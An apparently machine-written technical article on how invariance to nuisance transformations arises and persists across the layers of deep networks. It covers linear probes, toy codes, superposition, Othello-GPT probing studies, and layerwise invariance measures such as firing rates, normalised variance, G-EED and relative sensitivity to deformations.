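# Tracing an invariance through the layers of a deep network, and the form in which later layers keep it

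## What does it mean for a layer to be invariant, and what would an unnatural basis be?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many simple steps in sequence, called layers. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the layers until the outputs are right for a large set of examples. Nobody specifies in advance what a middle layer should compute. Training often produces invariance, which means that the network responds in the same way to inputs that differ only in something irrelevant to its task. For example, an animal classifier gives the label "dog" whether the dog is on the left or right of the picture, and a language model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question.

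We can infer little about a network's internal layers from the invariance of its output. If a network outputs "dog" wherever the dog appears in the image, the dog's position stopped mattering at some layer, and every later layer still had to carry "dog" forward. Those layers might keep it in the form they received, or they might convert it to another format, loosely called an "unnatural basis", where the usual tools fail to find it. Whether networks do this is mostly an empirical question, but a fair part of the disagreement comes from the terminology.

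### Layers, activations and probes

A layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations for each input, and this list can be treated as a vector, a single point in a space with 512 axes. In the neuron basis, each axis is the activation of one unit. Other bases describe the same space equally well, because rotating the axes changes the numbers that describe each point but doesn't move the point. A direction in the space is an arrow, and reading a direction means taking a weighted sum of the activations, with the arrow's components as the weights.

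Weighted sums matter because a typical layer begins by computing them from the incoming activations. It then passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Anything a weighted sum can pick out is therefore available to the next layer in one step.

This reasoning also underlies the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The probe is a classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$, applied to the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$. It forms one weighted sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities. Training fits $W$ and $b$ to predict a label and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe does well, a flat boundary in activation space separates the classes.

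A probe's accuracy can rise with depth even though information about the input cannot, because each layer works only with what the layer before it passes on. (Formally, in a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ the mutual information satisfies $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, the data processing inequality.) Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probe's error on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photographs fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers held the same information about the picture or less, but in a form the probe could use more easily. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of image data. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone standing near the lion.

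A variable is *linearly accessible* in a layer if a linear probe can read it after training on examples from all the contexts of interest. Two researchers can get opposite results from the same layer if one of them trains the probe on only some of those contexts.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write $x$ for an input, $T$ for a change to it (moving the object from right to left, say) and $f(x)$ for the activations of a layer. The layer is invariant to $T$ if

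$$f(Tx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The nuisance variable is what $T$ changes, and the invariant content is what $T$ leaves unchanged and the network should keep, such as the identity of an object or the meaning of a sentence.

Equivariance asks for less. The response may change, but always in the same way:

$$f(Tx) = M f(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

with one fixed matrix $M$ for all inputs. Shift a photograph by a few pixels and the feature maps of a convolutional layer shift along with it, so $M$ is itself a shift. Invariance is the case in which $M$ leaves everything where it was. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the everyday versions: mirroring a photograph should leave the label "dog" alone, whereas rotating it should rotate the box that an object detector draws around the dog.

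*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) requires $M$ to be simple, for instance linear. Without this limit, any layer that kept everything about its input would count as equivariant to every transformation, because a map from $f(x)$ to $f(Tx)$ would always exist. The map could decode the picture, apply $T$, and encode the result. With the limit, equivariance also depends on the format in which the layer holds the information. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, use equivariance to separate two cases that a test of invariance alone doesn't distinguish. A response may change under $T$ because the layer has lost information, or because it holds the same information along other directions, which is re-encoding.

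A toy world with four pictures is enough to show the rest. Each picture contains a square ($s = +1$) or a circle ($s = -1$), on the right ($p = +1$) or on the left ($p = -1$). Shape is the content and position is the nuisance, so $T$ flips the sign of $p$. Code A is a layer whose two units have activations $(s, p)$. The first unit is invariant, but the layer as a whole is not, because moving the object flips the second activation.

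Code B is Code A rotated by 45 degrees:

$$\left(\frac{s-p}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{s+p}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A square on the right gives $(0, \sqrt2)$ and a square on the left gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$. Moving an object swaps the two activations, so neither unit is invariant. But the sum of the two activations, divided by $\sqrt2$, equals $s$. A linear probe makes no mistakes on this layer, and the direction it reads is as invariant as the first unit of Code A.

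"Invariant" can describe a whole layer, a single unit, or a subspace, meaning a set of directions whose readings all stay the same under $T$, whether or not any unit's axis is among them. Published measures differ in which of these they use. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) defines invariance for each feature separately and then averages over the layer. Such a score correctly shows that Code B has no invariant unit, but it misses the invariant direction.

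### An exact invariance lasts, a partial one need not

Let $f_1$ stand for all the layers up to some point and $f_2$ for all the layers after it. Kvinge and colleagues prove in one line that if $f_1$ is invariant, so is the whole network:

$$f_2(f_1(Tx)) = f_2(f_1(x)).$$

The later layers receive identical numbers for the two inputs, so they cannot return different outputs. Training those layers cannot undo the invariance.

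The converse is false, so an invariant output is no evidence that any earlier layer was invariant. Their counterexample is the average of two numbers, $(x+y)/2$, which does not change when the numbers are swapped. It can be computed in two steps. The first step doubles $x$ to get $(2x, y)$, and the next adds the first entry to twice the second entry and divides by four. Neither step is invariant to the swap on its own, but the full computation is.

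The guarantee also holds only if the invariance is exact. A layer with activations $(s,\ 0.01p)$ barely responds to position by most measures of distance, but the next layer can multiply the second activation by 100 and recover Code A in full. Kvinge and colleagues point out that their proposition covers only exact invariance, which trained networks do not generally reach.

Nothing guarantees that an invariant unit or subspace will survive into the next layer, because that layer can mix it with the rest. One linear step turns Code A into Code B, which has no invariant unit but still has an invariant direction. A nonlinear step can remove the direction too. From $s$ and $p$, a layer can compute $|s+p| - 1$, using two ReLU units for the absolute value. This is $+1$ when the two signs agree and $-1$ when they differ, so it equals the product $sp$. If the layer also passes $p$ along, the result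 is Code D, with activations $(sp, p)$. Moving the object now flips the sign of both activations and therefore of every weighted sum of them, so no direction in the layer is invariant. The shape can still be recovered, since $sp$ times $p$ is $s$. Another step of the same kind, $|sp + p| - 1$, restores a unit that responds to shape alone, so this partial kind of invariance can disappear in one layer and return in a later one.

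Once a layer's whole state is exactly invariant to a nuisance variable such as position, later layers cannot use a code that depends on that variable. They can still re-encode an object's shape, but they must encode it the same way for objects on the left and on the right, because the state no longer distinguishes the two.

All of this assumes that the later layers receive nothing except the state that the researcher measured. Two common designs break the assumption.

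Long skip connections can make a test of invariance at a single layer misleading, because they carry activations past a stretch of layers and feed them in further on. Alain and Bengio built an extreme case, a 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a skip connection around the entire first half. The network trained successfully, but their probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half. A test there could easily suggest that the network had become invariant to which digit it received, even though the second half was still classifying digits from the copy carried by the skip connection. The short skips inside a residual network, where each block computes $x + r(x)$, don't cause this problem if one measures the sum, since the sum is all that the next block receives, but measuring $r(x)$ alone can mislead in the same way.

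The other case is the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position (a token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a game, a move), and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads in each layer copy information between positions, so the vector at a single position is only part of the state.

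For the argument about persistence to hold in a transformer, the state has to include the vectors at all the positions that later layers can draw on. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a description of the board or the rules. Before the first attention step, the vector at the latest move depends only on that move and, at most, its place in the list, so it is exactly invariant to which other moves came earlier. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a probe on such vectors to tell empty squares from occupied ones. It was right 76.8% of the time before the first attention heads and 98.9% of the time directly after them. The invariance disappeared in one step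 because the other positions still held the earlier moves. When Li and colleagues edited the network's record of the board at the latest move, they expected an edit at one layer to have little effect, since later layers would draw in unedited information from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at every following layer.

### Four things "unnatural basis" can mean

The phrase "unnatural basis" has no agreed definition. The closest earlier term is probably "natural basis", which *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used for the axes of the units. That paper argued that the natural basis was no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, a claim that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) disputes. In this usage, any direction that does not line up with a unit is unnatural. People who worry that later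 layers hide an invariance usually mean something stronger: directions that change from layer to layer or from context to context, or a code that no linear probe can read.

These can differ in the toy world. The table also includes Code C, which has a third unit that responds to the combination of shape and position with strength $c$.

| Code | Activations | Effect of moving the object | Cosine between the shape directions at the two positions | Probe trained on both positions | Probe trained at one position, tested at the other |
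|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(s, p)$ | flips unit 2 | 1 | always right | always right |
| B | A rotated by 45° | swaps the units | 1 | always right | always right |
| C, $c = 0.5$ | $(s, p, 0.5sp)$ | flips units 2 and 3 | 0.6 | always right | always right |
| C, $c = 2$ | $(s, p, 2sp)$ | flips units 2 and 3 | −0.6 | always right | always wrong |
| D | $(sp, p)$ | flips both units | −1 | at most 3 of 4 | always wrong |

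All of these codes are equivariant, with a perfectly simple matrix $M$. Equivariance alone does not settle whether a probe can read the shape.

Code B is the pure case of a code whose directions do not line up with units, and a probe can read it easily. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why such codes are to be expected in some parts of a network. If only linear steps read and write a vector, we can multiply it by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the next set of weights. This can change every coordinate without changing what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, and give word embeddings and the residual stream as examples. A ReLU makes the units special because it acts on each one separately. Training may then favour codes that line up with the units, though it does not have to.

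Superposition is another reason for codes to lie off the unit axes. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, a feature being some property of the input that the network tracks. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere, because each active feature looks a little like several others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring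 directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so reading one feature picks up almost a third of its neighbour. Features can also lie off the unit axes without superposition, as in code B, which stores two features in two dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the same point about rotated codes in general, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that units which respond to several unrelated things also occur in models with spare capacity.

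**Directions that change between layers.** Suppose one layer uses Code A and the next uses Code B. The shape direction turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and the cosine between the two is 0.71. After this direction drift, a probe carried over unchanged from the earlier layer reads $(s-p)/\sqrt2$. It gives the right answer for a square on the left or a circle on the right, but it gives zero for the other two pictures, which doesn't identify the shape. A new probe trained on the later layer gets all four right. Drift therefore makes old probes unreliable but doesn't harm the network, provided that the later weights have turned as well. Comparing directions makes sense only if the two layers share a coordinate system. That is plausible along a residual stream, where each layer adds to the same vector. In a plain stack of layers, the seventh unit of one layer has no particular relation to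 the seventh unit of the next.

**Directions that change between contexts.** Here a single layer is enough. Code C follows the setting of Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, who work with two binary variables and an interaction between them. At each position, subtract the activations for a circle from those for a square. On the right the difference is $(2, 0, 2c)$ and on the left it is $(2, 0, -2c)$. The cosine between these two shape directions is

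$$\frac{4 - 4c^2}{4 + 4c^2} = \frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2},$$

which is 0.6 for $c = 0.5$ and −0.6 for $c = 2$. Yang and colleagues call this cosine the abstraction score (it is also known as the parallelism score), and a later section takes up their theory of it. The everyday version is the old observation about word vectors, that the step from "queen" to "king" runs roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man".

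A probe fitted only on objects on the right can use both units 1 and 3, since both track shape there. The usual fit weights them in proportion to how strongly they respond, as $(1, 0, c)$. The probe's score is then $s(1+c^2)$ for objects on the right and $s(1-c^2)$ for objects on the left. With $c = 0.5$, these are $1.25s$ and $0.75s$, so the probe is still correct on the left but by a smaller margin. With $c = 2$, they are $5s$ and $-3s$, and the probe classifies every square on the left as a circle. Centring the activations by subtracting each position's average before scoring does not help, because the error comes from the probe's direction, not from a shift in the average. A probe's cross-context generalization is its accuracy in a context it was not trained on. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP).

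A probe trained on both positions puts all its weight on unit 1 and makes no errors, whatever the value of $c$. At $c = 2$, one researcher could correctly report that the layer holds shape in a perfectly readable and invariant unit, and another could correctly report that the shape code reverses when the object moves. Data from only one position give the usual fitting methods no basis for favoring unit 1 over unit 3.

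**No linear probe can read Code D.** The squares sit at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the circles at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so each shape occupies opposite corners. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ gave both squares a positive score and both circles a negative one. The activations of the two squares add to zero, so their scores sum to $2b$, and $b$ must be positive. The circles' activations also add to zero, so $b$ must be negative, which is a contradiction. A linear probe can classify three of the four points correctly, for example with the score $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activations. Code C approaches Code D as $c$ grows, because the cosine tends to −1 and, if the overall size of the activations is limited, unit 1's activation shrinks until it is lost in noise. The difference between a context-dependent code and a nonlinear one may in practice be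 one of degree.

Othello-GPT is a real case much like Code D. Li and colleagues probed it for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Guessing "empty" every time is right for about 53% of squares. The error of their linear probes never fell below 20%, while a small nonlinear probe got down to 1.7%, and they concluded that the network's record of the board had no simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues probed the same trained network for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. In their runs, a linear probe for black, white and empty reached at most 75% accuracy, while one for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%. Colour corresponds to $s$, the turn to $p$, and ownership to their product. They also pushed the activations along the ownership directions to "flip" a piece. The network's predicted moves then matched the altered board with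 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 with no intervention, so the network uses these directions to predict moves.

The linear probe for colour reached 75% by picking up where each player placed discs, and nothing about the later captures that change a disc's colour, so the 75% doesn't show that colour is partly linear. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by giving a linear probe a list of who placed a disc where, without the captures. Adding the network's activations to that list changed the accuracy for black and white by −0.001, but raised it for mine and theirs by 0.180.

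*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls "mine" and "yours" the "more natural choice" of labels, since whether a move is legal depends on who owns each piece, not on its colour. On this view, the researchers used the unnatural basis when they asked about colour. Elhage and colleagues remark more generally that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The same is true of the toy example. If one wants to know whether shape and position have the same sign, Code D gives one unit to each variable, just as Code A does for shape.

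## How is invariance measured at each layer, and does it grow with depth?

A direct test of $f(Tx) = f(x)$ is to compare each layer's activations for an image with its activations for a shifted or rotated copy. Trained networks almost never produce identical activations for the two, so the test needs a score for how close they are, measured relative to some reference scale. A change of 2 is tiny for a unit whose activations range over hundreds but enormous for one that hardly varies. Published scores differ mostly in what they divide by, and this choice affects whether invariance seems to grow with depth.

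### Firing rates

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed the earliest of these scores. They borrowed a notion from neuroscience: a unit "fires" when its activation passes a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each unit, so that it fires for about 1% of random inputs. This is the unit's global firing rate, $G(i)$. They then found the inputs that excite the unit most, transformed each of them slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. That fraction is the local firing rate, $L(i)$, and the score is

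$$S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)}.$$

When $G(i) = 0.01$, the highest possible score is 100, and a score of 50 means the unit kept firing for half of the transformed inputs. Dividing by $G$ prevents a unit from scoring well by firing all the time, since $L$ and $G$ would then both be 1.

Some of the test inputs were synthetic gratings (patterns of stripes), which a computer can shift or rotate exactly. Others came from video at 60 frames per second, where the transformed versions of a patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. The video included changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth.

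The effect of depth depended heavily on the type of network. In stacked autoencoders, whose layers learn one after another to reconstruct their own input, the score rose only modestly over three layers. The rise was real, since it held up over 100 retrained copies at each depth ($p < 10^{-60}$), but the deeper networks paid for better invariance to rotation with slightly worse invariance to translation. In single-layer networks, the right settings for sparsity and weight decay raised the score from 25.9 to 32.4, which was more than extra layers achieved. The other network was a convolutional deep belief network, which has convolution and pooling built in. (Pooling merges the activations of neighbouring units into one, here by a kind of maximum.) It improved much more:

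| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Gratings, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Larger windows may explain part of this rise. A pooling unit in the first layer covers 11 × 11 pixels of the image, while one in the second layer covers 31 × 31. A shift of a few pixels moves a pattern across a much larger share of the smaller window, so it is a harder test for the first layer.

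The score also ignores changes in activation that stay above a unit's threshold, so a unit with a threshold of 5 whose activation falls from 20 to 6 counts as perfectly invariant. In the experiments on depth, a layer's score was the average over only the highest-scoring 20% of its units. Goodfellow and colleagues had good reason to do this, because an average over all units would penalise an excellent layer that represents an object's position with some units and its identity with others. But the score can then rise with depth while most of the layer's units remain as sensitive as before.

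### Variance over shifts, variance over images

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, dropped the threshold and compared two variances of a unit's activation $a$. One is the variance across transformed versions of a single image, averaged over images. The other is the variance across images under a single transformation, averaged over transformations. Their normalised variance is

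$$\mathrm{NV}(a) = \frac{\text{mean over images of } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{transformations}}(a)}{\text{mean over transformations of } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{images}}(a)}.$$

Suppose a unit outputs 10, 11 and 9 for one image under three shifts, and 2, 3 and 1 for another image under the same shifts. The sample variance over shifts, which divides by one less than the number of values, is 1 for both images. Under any one shift, the outputs for the two images differ by 8, so the variance over images is 32. The ratio of the variance over shifts to the variance over images is 1/32, or about 0.03. (Dividing by the full number of values instead gives a ratio of 0.04.) The unit's output therefore depends far more on which image it receives than on the image's position.

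A ratio of 0 means exact invariance, and a ratio of 1 means that the transformation changes the activation about as much as changing the image does. Dead units give the same activation to every input, so both variances are 0. Quiroga and colleagues assign these units a ratio of 1 because their invariance is not useful.

They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They used augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of the training images, with 25 rotations, 25 changes of scale or 25 translations. Networks trained on more varied transformations scored as more invariant, as expected. The difference was mostly in the fully connected layers near the output, with an occasional smaller one in the last convolutional layer. A stricter test used analysis of variance to check whether each unit's average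 activation was the same under every transformation, and nearly all units failed it.

Quiroga and colleagues also ran the firing-rate score on the same networks. It didn't rise with augmentation and often fell, and they concluded that it was a poor measure. Their result isn't enough to reject the original score, though, because they had changed it in two ways. They computed the local firing rate over a whole set of images, where the original used only the inputs that excite the unit most. They also estimated the 1% threshold from a normal distribution to save memory.

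Because of the second change, they found different scores before and after the ELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The original score would be the same before and after, since the ELU is strictly increasing and the top 1% of a unit's activations therefore remain the top 1%.

### Distance from the average response

Both scores so far treat each unit separately. Kvinge and colleagues proposed a family of measures, G-empirical equivariance deviation or G-EED, that can take in a whole layer at once. $G$ is a set of transformations, for example the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. For each image $x$, average the layer's activation vector over all transformed versions to get $\hat f(x)$. Then measure how far the individual versions lie from that average:

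$$\mathcal{E}(f, G) = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{|D|\,|G|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{g \in G} \lVert f(gx) - \hat f(x) \rVert .$$

$D$ is the set of test images and $M$ is the average distance between the activation vectors of different images. For the unit in the example above, the deviations from the average are 0, 1 and 1 for each image, with a mean of 0.67. The two unshifted images are 8 apart, so the score is about 0.08. This score is larger than the variance ratio because neither the deviations nor the distance between images is squared.

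Kvinge and colleagues justify dividing by $M$ with a scaling argument. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but without $M$ it would make the deviation ten times as large.

The same family includes a test for equivariance. In a convolutional layer, the activations form channels, each a small map of where in the image one filter responded. If the layer is equivariant to rotation in the simplest way, rotating the image rotates every map and changes nothing else. The channelwise version of G-EED checks this by comparing each channel's map for the rotated image with the rotated copy of its map for the original image.

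Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, along with ten networks that had rotation equivariance hard-coded into their layers. (They left out the digit 9, which looks like a 6 when upside down.) All of them passed 98% accuracy, and the hard-coded networks were more equivariant, as expected. In the ordinary networks, the final feature vectors and outputs became more invariant during training, but no layer became more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the very start. They conclude that augmentation doesn't tend to produce invariance through learned equivariant layers, and that the final layers seem to supply it. This conflicts with a common account of how invariance arises, in which equivariant layers keep track of the rotation in an orderly way and pooling near the end discards it.

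They point out a gap in this conclusion. Rotating the image might both rotate the maps and swap them, so that the pattern from the channel for horizontal edges appears in the channel for vertical ones. A map-by-map comparison would miss this kind of equivariance. The hard-coded networks have it by design, and it requires filters that are rotated copies of one another. Kvinge and colleagues searched for such copies in AlexNet, an older image classifier, using 90-degree rotations. They found no sign that augmented training creates them, but they sampled the filters at random and call the search preliminary.

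### Two controls

An untrained network is the simplest control, and it can reveal a flaw in a measure. Kvinge and colleagues computed G-EED at the output using a distance between probability distributions, without normalisation. By this score, networks with random weights were far more invariant to rotation than either kind of trained network, probably because an untrained network gives much the same output for any input. At the final feature vector, where the score is normalised by dividing by $M$, the untrained networks were the least invariant by a wide margin.

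Once the score is divided by the distance between different images, it can fall either because versions of the same image have moved closer together or because different images have moved further apart. When cosine similarity was used instead of distance, the ordinary networks scored as more invariant than the hard-coded ones with normalisation, but less invariant without it. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the hard-coded networks cluster the rotated copies of a digit more tightly, while the ordinary networks are better at spreading different digits out. Both may be equally useful for a classifier, but only the tighter clustering is invariance under the definition.

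Untrained networks are a useful baseline for layer-by-layer profiles too. Quiroga and colleagues measured 30 untrained copies of one network, each with different random weights, and 30 trained copies. Within each group, the profiles across layers were nearly identical. A good part of any such profile therefore comes from the architecture, the images and the choice of transformation, and only the difference between trained and untrained profiles reflects what the network learned. Most of that difference appeared within the first one or two passes through the training data. The early convolutional layers changed only slightly, and the later layers changed more, mostly towards greater invariance.

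The other control compares the transformation with random noise. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied diffeomorphisms, which are smooth deformations, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it a little. Write $\tau x$ for the deformed picture and $x + \eta$ for the picture with random noise on every pixel. The noise has the same overall size as the change that the deformation makes to the pixels. The relative sensitivity is

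$$R_f = \frac{\langle \lVert f(\tau x) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x + \eta) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle},$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average (or a median) over pictures and perturbations. A layer that simply shrinks everything by a factor of ten reduces the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so $R_f$ stays put. It falls below 1 only if the layer responds less to deformations than to arbitrary changes of the same size.

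Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 for every architecture tested. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 in the best architectures of the time. A plain fully connected network also started at 1, but training increased its $R_f$. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error roughly followed $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, with a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. By that formula, a network with $R_f = 0.01$ would misclassify about 2% of images and one with $R_f = 1$ about 20%. This correlation across architectures doesn't establish that lowering $R_f$ by itself would lower the error.

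A network can reach a low $R_f$ by becoming more sensitive to noise, without becoming less sensitive to deformations in absolute terms. Petrini and colleagues measured the numerator (sensitivity to deformations) and the denominator (sensitivity to noise) separately, dividing each by the typical difference between two images. With more training data, sensitivity to noise always rose, while sensitivity to deformations rose in some networks and fell in others. Neither sensitivity alone predicted accuracy nearly as well as their ratio did.

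### Does it grow with depth?

Invariance grows with depth when measured by relative sensitivity, $R_f$. Petrini and colleagues found that $R_f \approx 1$ at every depth before training. After training, it decreases steadily from layer to layer, with the gain in invariance spread over the whole network. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues found the same decline in networks of the VGG family (plain stacks of convolutional layers) and asked what causes it in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022).

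Tomasini and colleagues considered two mechanisms that could explain the decline in $R_f$. In spatial pooling, a layer averages over neighbouring positions, which removes information about exactly where a feature was. A convolutional layer can learn to do this without a dedicated pooling step by making the weights in a filter nearly equal. In channel pooling, a layer combines several channels whose filters are transformed versions of one another, so that the sum stays the same whichever version the image contains. To separate the two, they randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers but left each filter unchanged, which destroys channel pooling and preserves spatial pooling. The rewiring would leave the $R_f$ curve unchanged if the decline came only from spatial pooling, and would flatten it if the decline came only from channel pooling. The result was in between,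 so the networks use both. In eight layers of VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, the filters of layers 2 to 6 became smooth, as spatial pooling requires. The filters of layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, and the drop in $R_f$ there depended more on the interaction between channels.

They also worked out a toy case in which a network has to judge whether two bright pixels are close together or far apart. Let $A_k$ be the width of the region of the input that a unit in layer $k$ responds to. With pure spatial pooling and filters that move one pixel at a time, sensitivity to deformations shrinks as $A_k^{-2}$ while sensitivity to noise grows as $A_k$, so that

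$$R_k \sim \frac{A_k^{-2}}{A_k} = A_k^{-3}.$$

Each doubling of the region cuts $R_k$ by a factor of eight, of which a factor of two comes from increased sensitivity to noise. If the filters move in jumps of their own width, deformation sensitivity shrinks only as $A_k^{-1}$, and $R_k$ falls by a factor of four instead. Sensitivity to noise grows despite the averaging because the ReLU sets the negative part of the noise to zero, so the positive part accumulates from layer to layer instead of cancelling. In this toy case the network does become less sensitive to deformations with depth, but by less than the fall in $R_k$ suggests.

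*Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) reports that pooling layers do not guarantee the deformation stability of a trained network. Pooling made untrained networks less sensitive to deformations, but after training on CIFAR-10, networks with and without pooling had nearly identical patterns of sensitivity across layers. The networks with pooling were too stable before training, and training reduced their stability, which suggests that more invariance is not always useful for the task.

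The steady decline that Petrini and colleagues found differs from the results of Quiroga and Kvinge, where most of the learned invariance appeared late. Much of the difference probably comes from the transformations studied. A slight stretch moves an edge by about a pixel, which averaging over neighbours can compensate for at any depth. A rotation by 45 degrees turns a vertical edge into a diagonal one, which excites entirely different channels in the early layers, and local averaging can't make those channels agree. The methods also differ. Kvinge and colleagues measured invariance only at the final feature vector and the output, and inferred that it arises in the late layers because they didn't find equivariance earlier.

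Invariance can also grow layer by layer for reasons unrelated to geometry. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, describes artificial data with a hierarchy like that of real objects, where a dog consists of a head and limbs, and a head of eyes, nose and mouth. Each feature can take several interchangeable forms, called synonyms. Deep networks learned to ignore the choice of synonym one layer at a time, but shallow networks did not learn to ignore it.

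### Searching for inputs that a unit treats as equal

All of these measures require the researcher to specify the transformation beforehand, but a unit may be invariant to something nobody thought to test. The alternative is to fix the response and search for inputs that produce it.

In *Diverse Feature Visualizations Reveal Invariances in Early Layers of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Cadena and colleagues optimised a batch of images together so that each excited a chosen unit strongly while the images differed from one another as much as possible. The unit is invariant to whatever varies across the finished batch. Even in early convolutional layers of the classifier VGG-19, some units were almost perfectly invariant to phase, meaning they respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. Others still responded when their preferred pattern was locally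 deformed.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) starts from a reference image and searches for a version that is as far from it as possible but keeps the unit's response. Maximising the distance in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, maximising it in the activations of a middle layer changed texture, and maximising it in those of a late layer changed pose. So the same unit can be invariant to several different kinds of change, and a search that uses only pixel distance will tend to find the least interesting of them.

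Such a search can prove that an invariance exists by producing the images. It doesn't estimate how common the invariance is among ordinary photographs, and a failed search doesn't show that a unit has no invariance.

### Robust outputs without invariant layers

Kvinge and colleagues showed with a counterexample that an invariant output is no evidence that any earlier layer is invariant. A trained network could, for example, have one set of units for dogs in sharp images and another for dogs in blurred images, and add their outputs at the last step. It would label both kinds of image correctly, even though no unit before that step responded to them alike.

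*Is Robustness to Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi et al., 2020) tested for this by training networks on some categories of object both with and without a transformation such as blur, and on the remaining categories only without it. If a layer had become invariant to blur in general, a blurred cat would produce the same activations as a sharp one, and the network would recognise it even if no cats had been blurred in training. When only a few categories were transformed in training, the networks mostly failed this test. They recognised blurred objects well in the categories that had been blurred in training, but without having invariant representations. Invariance emerged as the number of transformed categories increased, much more clearly for local changes like blurring than for geometric ones like rotation.

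Moskalev and colleagues reached a similar view of rotation in *On Genuine Invariance Learning Without Weight-Tying* (2023). They compared networks that learn invariance from data with networks whose shared weights guarantee it. A network that had learned from data could classify every rotated copy of an image correctly and still arrive at its decision differently for different angles. Its learned invariance depended on the training data and became unreliable when the inputs changed.

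The G-EED results are slightly more favorable to learned invariance. Kvinge and colleagues tested their digit networks on noisy digits, letters from other alphabets and grey photographs. At the final feature vector, the ordinary networks trained with augmentation were still much more invariant than untrained ones, and close to the hard-coded ones. So some learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar images, though Kvinge and colleagues describe the effect as mild.

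### What single units miss

Code B from the toy world shows a limit of the firing-rate score and the variance ratio. Its two units hold $(s-p)/\sqrt2$ and $(s+p)/\sqrt2$, where $s$ is the shape and $p$ the position. We can compute the variance ratio over all four pictures, with "leave the object" and "move it to the other side" as the transformations, dividing by the full number of values in each variance to keep the arithmetic simple. Moving the object changes each unit's activation by $\sqrt2$, which gives a variance of 0.5, and the variance across the four pictures is 1. Both units therefore have a ratio of 0.5, which suggests a layer with a weak, blurry invariance, even though their sum depends on shape alone and has a ratio of 0.

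In Code A, where one unit holds $s$ and the other $p$, the ratios are 0 and 1. The average over the layer is 0.5 in both codes, so it can't distinguish them. Looking for the best unit finds the invariance only in Code A. The firing-rate score also misses the invariance in Code B, where the first unit responds most to a square on the left, and its activation drops from $\sqrt2$ to 0 when the square moves to the right.

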